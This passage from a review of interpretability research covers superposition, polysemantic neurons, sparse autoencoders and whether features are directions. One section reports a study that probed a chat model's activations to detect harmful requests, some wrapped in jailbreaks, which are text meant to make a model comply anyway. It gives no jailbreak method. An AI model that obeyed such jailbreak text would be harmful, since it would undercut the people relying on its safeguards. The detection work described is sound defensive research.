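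The weights also showed one way the network limited interference between features. Suppose a neuron takes feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and passes its activation to output A with weight ½ and to output B with weight 2. When A = 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which contributes the correct 1 to output A but a false 4 to output B. When B = −1, the activation is ½, which contributes the correct 1 to output B and only a false ¼ to output A. Almost all the interference therefore runs from A to B. A second neuron strongly inhibits output B whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero.

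Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, recovering the features would mean reconstructing the larger network.

### Mixed neurons with room to spare

Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, when features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains polysemantic neurons entirely in this way, as the result of describing a space with the wrong axes. In its examples, which come from the image classifier ResNet50, one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-dwelling birds and combination locks. This explanation works well for a space like the residual stream, but where the basis is privileged, as inside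 an MLP, one also has to explain why the features don't line up with the neurons.

The blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* offers several possible reasons. Training may settle on a good but imperfect solution that happens to mix features, which the post considers one of the likeliest alternatives to superposition. The best solution may also need mixed neurons. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

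xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Neurons that approximate the first square respond when either x or y is large, so they look polysemantic to someone who regards x and y as the features. But there are only two inputs and two dimensions, so there is no superposition. One could equally say that x + y and x − y are the real features and the neurons are monosemantic.

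When there is no superposition, some change of axes gives every feature its own axis, but superposition makes this impossible because there are more features than axes. Methods that assume a small number of underlying variables, as most research on "disentangled" representations does, can therefore separate features only when there is no superposition.

The post's author acknowledges having no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and still expects superposition to cause a substantial share of the polysemanticity that researchers see. The post does not estimate how often the other causes apply.

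### Accidents of initialisation

Mixed neurons can also arise by chance, which Lecomte et al. call incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Because training starts from random weights, each neuron initially responds slightly more to some features than others. If training also favours having few neurons active at once, the neuron that initially responds most to a feature tends to become the only one that represents it. Sometimes the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and ends up representing both.

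A preliminary report on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how often this happens. With m neurons, the chance that two given features start out with the same favourite neuron is 1/m. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/2m.

A network with 100 features and 1,000 neurons would have about five collisions, even though it has ten neurons for every feature. In about half of them, the two features pull the neuron in the same direction and compete until it stops representing at least one of them. In the other half, they pull in opposite directions, the ReLU hides the interference, and the neuron stays polysemantic. The network would end up with two or three unnecessary polysemantic neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons in the experiments roughly matched this estimate.

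Adding neurons is a poor remedy, because avoiding these accidents takes a number of neurons on the order of the square of the number of features, whereas superposition is unnecessary once a network has as many neurons as features. The report suggests a less demanding fix, which the researchers had not tried. It involves copying a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise and training a bit longer, in the hope that each copy takes over one of the features.

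The experiments used a network much like the 2022 toy model, with an added penalty on activations, and showed it only one feature at a time. A commenter objected that presenting features one at a time might be responsible for the whole effect. If two features sometimes occurred together, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training might separate them. One of the researchers agreed that this needed testing but said that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. Lecomte et al. later found that noise in the neurons can cause the same effect as the penalty, so the penalty, at least, is not essential.

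### Features that occur together

Most of the toy experiments assume that features occur independently, but real features don't. For example, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same photographs. In the pentagon, the squared error is 0.4 when two neighbours are active and 2.2 when two non-neighbours are, so a network should avoid putting features that often appear together on non-neighbouring corners.

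Elhage and colleagues found this kind of behaviour when they made some features always appear together. When the network had enough room, it stored these features in perpendicular directions. With less room it placed them close together, and with even less it merged them, keeping only (a + b)/√2 and discarding their difference. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes their interference.

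Interference in a real network is therefore unlikely to look like random noise. The toy results also suggest that features that appear together could be almost perpendicular even in a layer with heavy superposition overall. A researcher who studied only one kind of text might then see very little superposition. The merging also complicates any count of features, because a merged pair takes up one direction and it is unclear whether to count it as one feature or two.

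For sparse autoencoders, though, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that the important quantity is how often two features are present together, so correlation may not be the right thing to measure. Two features that are each present in half of inputs occur together in a quarter of them even if they are independent.

### Storing features and reading them out

How many features can fit in a layer? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that the answer depends on how the network reads them out. They assume that the layer stores m features as directions and that at most k of them are active at once, and ask how many dimensions d the layer needs. Leaving out constant factors, the answers are:

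| Readout | Enough dimensions | Dimensions no method can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | k log(m/k) | not part of their new result |
| Linear | k² log m | (k²/log k) · log(m/k) |

The result for arbitrary methods comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The upper and lower bounds for linear readout are new and nearly match.

The k² arises because interference from the active features adds up. If k features are active and the error on each must stay below ε, each one can contribute at most about ε/k to the reading of another. Random directions in d dimensions typically have overlaps of about 1/√d, so d must be at least about k²/ε². The factor log m covers the extra dimensions needed to keep the overlaps small for all the features at once.

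In both cases m appears only inside a logarithm, so if k stays fixed, the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its dimensions. This supports the claim that large-scale superposition is possible. The number of active features, k, has a much larger effect on the dimensions needed. Doubling k roughly doubles them for the best nonlinear readout but roughly quadruples them for linear readout.

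Linear readout matters because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums. If only an elaborate algorithm can recover a feature, the feature is present in some sense, but a single neuron in the next layer cannot pick it out. Adding a neuron's bias and activation function to the readout does not help much. Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound still holds when the task is only to decide whether each feature is present.

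They also correct the usual picture that features are stored in almost perpendicular directions. The toy model stores and reads each feature along the same direction, but a network can use a different direction for each. To read "cat" accurately, the direction that reads "cat" has to be nearly perpendicular to the direction that stores "happy", but the directions that store "happy" and "cat" can be close together. So a large overlap between two storage directions does not show that the network confuses the features.

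These bounds require the readout to work for every combination of k features. Typical combinations are easier because positive and negative interference partly cancel, so the total grows like √k instead of k. The difference matters if someone deliberately chooses inputs to cause interference. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models' vulnerability to such adversarial inputs more than tripled as superposition formed.

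### Computing with superposed features

A network also needs to combine the features it stores. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that has to compute the logical AND of every pair of m features, which is whether both are present. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1), so 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

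Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and makes it fire if at least two of them are present. If a neuron's subset contains A, B and C, its firing doesn't distinguish "A and B" from "A and C". To detect "A and B", the network averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B. If A and B are present, all of these neurons fire. If A and C are present, only the few whose subsets also contain C fire, so the average stays near zero. Every neuron is highly polysemantic, yet the answers are accurate as long as few features are active at once.

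If the input features are in superposition too, the number of neurons needed grows no faster than about m<sup>2/3</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the number of pairs grows as m². Hänni and colleagues also proved that sufficiently wide networks with random weights contain the answers in a form that a linear readout can recover. Training therefore might not have to produce anything as specific as their construction.

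However, their results describe what happens as m becomes very large, and the logarithmic factors can be huge. In the proof for features that are not in superposition, the number of neurons grows as the eighth power of log m. For 1,000 features, with natural logarithms and no constant factor, that is about five million neurons, ten times as many as the obvious method needs. The construction would need fewer neurons than the obvious method only above about 10,000 features. The results also cover only features that are either present or absent, so they show that this kind of computation is possible in principle but give little evidence of how much of it real networks do.

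Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proved the first lower bounds on the resources a network needs to compute in superposition. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions the stored vector needs for the network to compute the AND of every pair of features, when the feature directions and inputs are random. For a million features with 20 active at a time, their formulas give about 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions for about 500 billion pairs.

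The range depends partly on what counts as success. Requiring all the answers to be right with high probability takes fewer dimensions than requiring the average number of errors to be close to zero. Many pairs share the same features, so one unlucky combination can cause many errors at once, which raises the average even if such combinations are rare. These figures limit only the width of the stored vector. The network as a whole would still be enormous, because in this setting each pair has its own readout unit.

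Li and colleagues also cite work by Bhagat and colleagues that distinguishes "compressed computation" from computation in superposition. A network that handles more functions than it has neurons is therefore not necessarily computing in superposition.

### A link to scaling laws

Larger language models make smaller prediction errors, and the improvement follows a regular curve called a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed that superposition helps explain this curve. They trained a version of the 2022 toy model in which some features are much more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights.

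With little superposition, the network stored the most common features and ignored the others. Its loss then depended on how common the ignored features were, so the curve of loss against width varied with the data. With strong superposition, it stored all the features, and most of the loss came from interference. When many directions share m dimensions and spread out as evenly as possible, their squared overlaps are about 1/m, so the loss was inversely proportional to the network's width for a wide range of data.

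The researchers then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every token. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m<sup>0.91</sup>, close to the predicted 1/m.

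This fits the theory but is only modest evidence for it. A vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens has to share a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so the output matrix has more directions than dimensions by design. Random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m. The measurements don't cover features in the middle of a network, which are the ones interpretability researchers most want to find.

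The loss curve does not distinguish superposition from other explanations either. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier theory that also predicts a loss proportional to 1/width but attributes it to averaging over many noisy copies of the same computation. They also acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in the layers, which their model leaves out. To explain the total loss, they assume that this part of it falls at a similar rate.

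### Evidence from real language models

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. They expected superposition itself to carry over and were much less sure about the geometry. Their best support was that the toy models agreed with four observations:

- Polysemantic neurons exist in many networks.
- Clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer.
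- InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer.
- Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. This layer may have to separate rare cases, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

The last two are more useful, because the theory predicts more mixing where features are rarer. But all four are about polysemantic neurons, which can have causes other than superposition. Nobody had measured how rare the features in these layers were, so even the link to sparsity was a guess.

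Measuring polysemanticity in language models is also difficult. A neuron that fires for river banks and savings banks may seem to represent two concepts when it responds only to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier work on superposition overlooked this problem, so some of the apparent mixing of concepts may come from the choice of test words.

The other main argument for superposition is that language models seem to have more to represent than they have dimensions. Language models store information about an enormous range of things, including people whose names make up fewer than one in a million tokens, but their layers have only thousands of dimensions. The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than the number of neurons writing to it. It is hard to see how a model could keep all this information separate without some superposition. But the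 argument depends on each piece of knowledge being a separate feature with its own direction. A model could instead represent many of them by combining a smaller set of reusable features, just as a few letters can spell many words.

If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, that would weaken the case for superposition among neurons in the MLP layers, but the residual stream those layers write to could still have a lot of it.

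Direct evidence of superposition in a language model would be a list of more features in one layer than the layer has dimensions, with tests showing that the model uses each feature separately. This evidence was easy to get in the toy models because the researchers had chosen the features themselves. In language models they have to find the features first, and the most common tool for that, the sparse autoencoder, already assumes much of what the evidence is supposed to show.

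## Whether sparse autoencoders recover a model's own features

Researchers further assumed that if superposition explains why neurons have mixed meanings, there should be a list of pure features behind the mixture that a suitable algorithm can recover from the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes such a list as canonical, which requires three properties. The list must be unique, with no equally good alternative; complete, with nothing missing that the model represents; and atomic, with no entry that breaks down into smaller ones.

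Most researchers hoped to recover a model's own features with an algorithm called the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. The SAE is a form of dictionary learning, and its dictionary is a long list of directions.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE has one hidden layer, and researchers train it on many activation vectors from one place in a language model. For an activation vector x it computes a reconstruction x̂ in two steps:

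f = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub> x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub> f + b<sub>dec</sub>

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a list f with one number for each latent. A latent is active if its number is above zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each column of W<sub>dec</sub>, a direction, by its latent's activation and adds up the results. Leask and colleagues trained a series of SAEs on GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The smallest SAE had 768 latents and the largest had 98,304, but on average only 35 to 44 latents were active at a time.

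With more latents than dimensions, there are many ways to rebuild the same vector. Training chooses among them by minimising

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ, so training favours descriptions that use few latents. Researchers fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

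The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents' activations, which makes the reconstruction worse. TopK SAEs drop the penalty, keep the k largest latent activations for each input and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold and set it to zero when it falls below that threshold. All these versions are trained to reconstruct the language model's activations accurately from a small number of latents. This training doesn't test how the model uses its activations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses a latent's direction.

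The first results were encouraging. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic, reported that SAEs found interpretable latents in small language models, as did a paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues. Bricken's group conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the model's true features. By 2024 researchers had applied the method to GPT-4 and, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, to Claude 3 Sonnet. In Sonnet, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz.

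In the same papers, one latent in a small SAE responded to base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It does little harm if the new latents are easy to recognise, but it leaves open which size of SAE, if any, recovers the model's own features.

### A cheaper code for "short"

The sparsity penalty can also make an SAE learn the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'" along perpendicular unit vectors p and c, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The parent feature p is present in 25% of inputs and the child feature c in 5%, and c never occurs without p. The SAE has two latents for these two features.

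One option is a latent along p and another along c. The alternative keeps the latent along p but points the other along p + c, which becomes (p + c)/√2 after scaling to length 1. Both dictionaries can rebuild every input exactly, but the penalties differ:

| Input | Share of inputs | Penalty with p and c | Penalty with p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
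| Parent and child | 5% | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Training favors the second dictionary because it has a lower sparsity penalty. This dictionary works only if the parent latent stays off when the child is present. The encoder can arrange this by taking the dot product of the input with p − c, which gives 1 for p and 1 − 1 = 0 for p + c. The parent latent then looks like a detector for "starts with S" but does not fire for "short".

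Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this problem "feature absorption" and showed that it happens in practice. They first trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, at the frequencies in the table, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. The data had no superposition and every feature was a direction, so the failure can't be explained by superposition or by features that aren't directions.

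In the SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, one latent in the third layer fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A second latent, which fires on the various forms of the word "short", fired instead. The second latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's is, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

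To test whether this affected the model's output, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information, which the SAE had encoded in the "short" latent rather than the "starts with S" latent.

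Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including TopK ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably misses many cases, because it counts only those in which the main latent is completely off and one other latent clearly takes over. A person who labels a "starts with S" latent by its strongest examples could not notice the gaps, because those examples all start with S.

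Sparsity can also favour combinations of features that are independent of each other. Leask and colleagues give the example of pictures that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe them with two active per picture. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active per picture. A larger dictionary may therefore be further from a list of atomic features than a smaller one.

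### Testing for missing and compound entries

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE lacked that information, and if it gets worse, the information is now counted twice. They could usually predict the outcome from the latents' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to add new information.

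Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. So part of what an SAE fails to reconstruct is information about identifiable features, and it would be a mistake to treat the error as noise.

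Larger dictionaries reduce SAE error, but with diminishing returns. Going from 768 latents to 98,304 cut it from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling only cut it from 1.21 to 1.14. Chanin and colleagues also cite work by Joshua Engels and others, who found that not all SAE error can be decomposed linearly. If so, adding more directions may never remove all of the error.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It reconstructed each direction from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The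 meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size.

This is good evidence that many latents in a large SAE are systematically related, but weaker evidence about which features are basic to the language model. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so its parts leave out almost half of what distinguishes one latent from another. A model could have a separate feature for Einstein that happens to lie near its features for scientists and Germans. The meta-SAE is also limited in how many entries it can use, so its parts could be compounds too. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

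### Same data, different lists

Researchers can test uniqueness without knowing the true features by training an SAE twice and comparing the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

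SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents between training runs, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in no other run. Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions, so a single run misses interpretable features that another would find. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents than smaller ones, though one would expect them to share more if bigger dictionaries were converging on the true list of features.

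Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Around 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of them, and around 10% in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test ignores the encoder, which makes it easier to pass, and partly because the SAEs are smaller.

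The unstable latents fired less often and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the importance of latents by removing them and checking how much the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions got worse. Removing unstable latents did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents.

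Together, though, the unstable latents occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and much the same part in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region but divide it up differently. A plane, for example, can be described by infinitely many pairs of axes, and if the data favour none of them, each run will settle on its own pair. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in directions with no special arrangement and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

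This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but the researchers don't claim that it produces all of them. The shared region is also large. By their measure it has 59 to 65% as many dimensions as the whole space, or about 450 to 500 in GPT-2, so any two regions of that size would overlap a good deal. The better evidence is that the most important directions within the region, taken from one run, also approximated the unstable latents of other runs well. If the explanation is right, it is a mistake to expect a separate direction for each feature there. Some of these regions might hold curved or circular features.

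Some researchers see the disagreement between runs as an engineering problem. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that the field should make consistency a goal, because otherwise people have to interpret every new SAE from scratch and cannot replicate each other's circuits. They reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, measured as the average similarity between paired latents. An average this high is compatible with the lower figures above. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

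Song and colleagues also found that TopK was much better than the L1 penalty at recovering artificial features, with scores of 0.97 and 0.63. On real models, however, Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs, and in the GPT-2 study only 0.3% of latents in the most stable L1 SAE were unstable. One difference is that Song and colleagues could set k to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. A more consistent SAE can also reconstruct activations less accurately. That L1 SAE explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK SAE.

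### Good descriptions of unreliable latents

A latent with a clear description may still be a poor detector of the thing described. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this without relying on descriptions. They collected 15 passages that activate a latent, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new passages that activated the latent, which they call its sensitivity.

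They applied the test to an SAE with a million latents, trained on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well. But of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were simply poor examples, human judges compared the original examples with 62 new passages that had failed to activate their latent. The judges rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the new passages that did activate their latent.

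About 6% of the apparently interpretable latents had serious gaps. That figure covers only latents that fired often enough and still fired on shortened passages. These two filters excluded 79% of the latents in SAEs of this size, so the true share could be quite different. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues compared. This fits with absorption becoming more common, though absorption is only one possible cause.

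In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that automatic methods still produced plausible descriptions of the latents. A random network's activations still depend on the input words, so a latent can respond consistently to a word or group of words. A good description alone is therefore no evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned.

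Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and a randomly initialised copy. Descriptions of the random network's latents could again score highly, but almost none of its latents reappeared across runs, whereas many of the trained network's did. The stable latents therefore reflect something GPT-2 learned in training, which is the best answer so far to the suspicion that SAEs only describe the text.

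### Harmful requests

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. The task was to use a Gemma 2 chat model's activations to detect harmful requests. Many of these requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get a model to comply anyway. The final test used prompts from new sources and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

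The researchers expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every coordinate of the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to do so. The results went the other way:

- Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- No single latent was good enough to fit even the training examples.
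- Probes using about 20 latents fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Sam Marks, a researcher who had used SAEs to find circuits, objected that this experiment did not test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly, because even a perfect decomposition might not produce probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts that people understand. Another commenter noted that a model's own concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmark's definition. An SAE that had found the model's concept would then score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's definition.

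Both objections weaken the comparison with a few latents, but they apply less to another of the team's results. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations, and these did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. Neither set of probes had to rely on a few latents, and both had the same target. The SAE had lost information relevant to the task, which is further evidence that its errors are more than noise.

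*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that SAE probes occasionally beat other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. SAEs had also seemed promising for spotting accidental patterns in datasets, but simpler methods could do that about as well.

The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority because of this and similar work by others. They still saw some use for SAEs, which had helped them debug their own dataset, but they thought a real breakthrough should have produced clear successes more easily. By December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was describing a wider move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards work that researchers can check against concrete tasks.

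This left a more modest view of what SAEs are for. One participant in the discussion of the DeepMind results compared them to clustering algorithms, which can reveal patterns even if their clusters aren't the only correct way to divide up the data. In 2025 Kenny Peng and others recommended using SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. This fits the evidence quite well, because a researcher looking for ideas can tolerate a latent that misses some examples of a concept and check what it suggests with other methods. A linear probe can't help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

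Marks thought that discovery accounts for only about 35% of the value of interpretability, and saw more value in cases where people know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. In one experiment, a classifier relied on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. Marks and colleagues identified the latents related to gender and removed their influence, without using any examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still thinks the general argument is sound.

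### The return of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg revived the idea of a single correct list of features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, that the directions are different enough for the features to be recoverable, and that the features occur in every combination, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions, they prove that only one list of M directions, ignoring order, can describe the activations exactly using at most K directions per input. Any shorter list would need at least 2K directions for some inputs.

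The earlier example of "short" violates the conditions in two ways because the child never occurs without the parent and both always have strength 1. If their strengths varied freely, no single latent along p + c could reconstruct every mixture of the two. Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem for parent and child features, which guarantees latents that fire at the right times but doesn't fully determine their directions.

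These theorems assume that atomic features exist, so they can't show that such features do exist. But the theory also makes the testable prediction that an SAE with too few latents should find the most common atomic features first and rarer ones as it grows. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, while a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation shared at most 15%.

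The theory also predicts that parent features lost to splitting will return in larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues found cases of this, such as a latent for text that begins with "a". The table gives the share of inputs with three longer prefixes on which it fired:

| Latents in the SAE | Active at a time | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
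| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the medium-sized SAE, latents for the longer prefixes had mostly replaced the parent latent. But the largest SAE could also have four times as many latents active at once. When the researchers raised the limit for the smaller SAEs to match, the dip disappeared. This suggests that the tight limit on active latents caused the dip, consistent with the arithmetic above, and that increasing size alone may not fix it. It may also help explain why Chanin and colleagues saw absorption increase with width.

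The results seriously challenge the view that SAE features simply become finer and less stable with size. However, they come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. The tests also compare directions and activations without changing them, so they are better evidence of whether a stable list of features exists than of whether a model computes with it.

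*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), published the same month, is less encouraging about SAEs on ordinary language models. Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 SAEs, paying particular attention to the latents that account for most of the total activation. Most evaluations weight all latents equally, which Smith and colleagues had already criticised for hiding uninterpretable latents that fire often. Zhang and Wang had one language model describe a latent and another use the description to rank three passages by how strongly they activate it. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

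That difference is small, though it held up under several checks. Duplication is a clearer problem. Latents in the dominant quarter had on average 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent. Some near-duplicate pairs split one direction between different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent fired mostly on "the" and another mostly on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Yet their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the activations had much the same effect on the model's output. Counting them as two features because they fire on different words would overstate how many distinct effects they have on the output.

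Newer designs try to fix such problems by changing the training objective. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activations by itself. In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent latent. For an input p + c, leaving that latent off gives a squared error of 2, while turning it on at strength 1 reduces the error to 1. Training therefore now favors firing the parent latent when the child is present. Smith and colleagues considered this substantial progress on absorption and compound latents. But in Zhang and Wang's comparison, the dominant latents of Matryoshka SAEs were still harder to describe than the rest, by four percentage points.

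The claim that a single trained SAE contains the model's own list of features failed these tests. Whether such a list exists is still an open question, though Peng and colleagues have made it easier to test. The best-supported claim is that SAEs find many interpretable directions that recur across training runs and depend on what the model has learned.

The GPT-2 study also provides some evidence of superposition. In that study, 52% of 16,384 latents were stable, which is about 8,500 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Splitting, compound latents and duplicates all inflate that number above the true count of features, but they would have to inflate it more than elevenfold for the features to fit without superposition. The evidence is still incomplete because nobody has shown that GPT-2 uses each of those directions separately.

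## Whether features are directions

A sparse autoencoder can only return directions, so its results depend on how far a model's features are directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that they are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers it reviewed cite the hypothesis to justify a method, such as a linear probe, without testing the hypothesis itself.

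### Three claims under one name

The oldest version of the hypothesis is that related items differ by a constant offset. It comes from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and others found that the offset from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the offset from "man" to "woman". How well this holds depends on the test. GloVe, a set of embeddings from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in one benchmark but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

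Another version is that a linear probe can detect a property by comparing a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. The 2022 version is that activations are weighted sums of feature directions.

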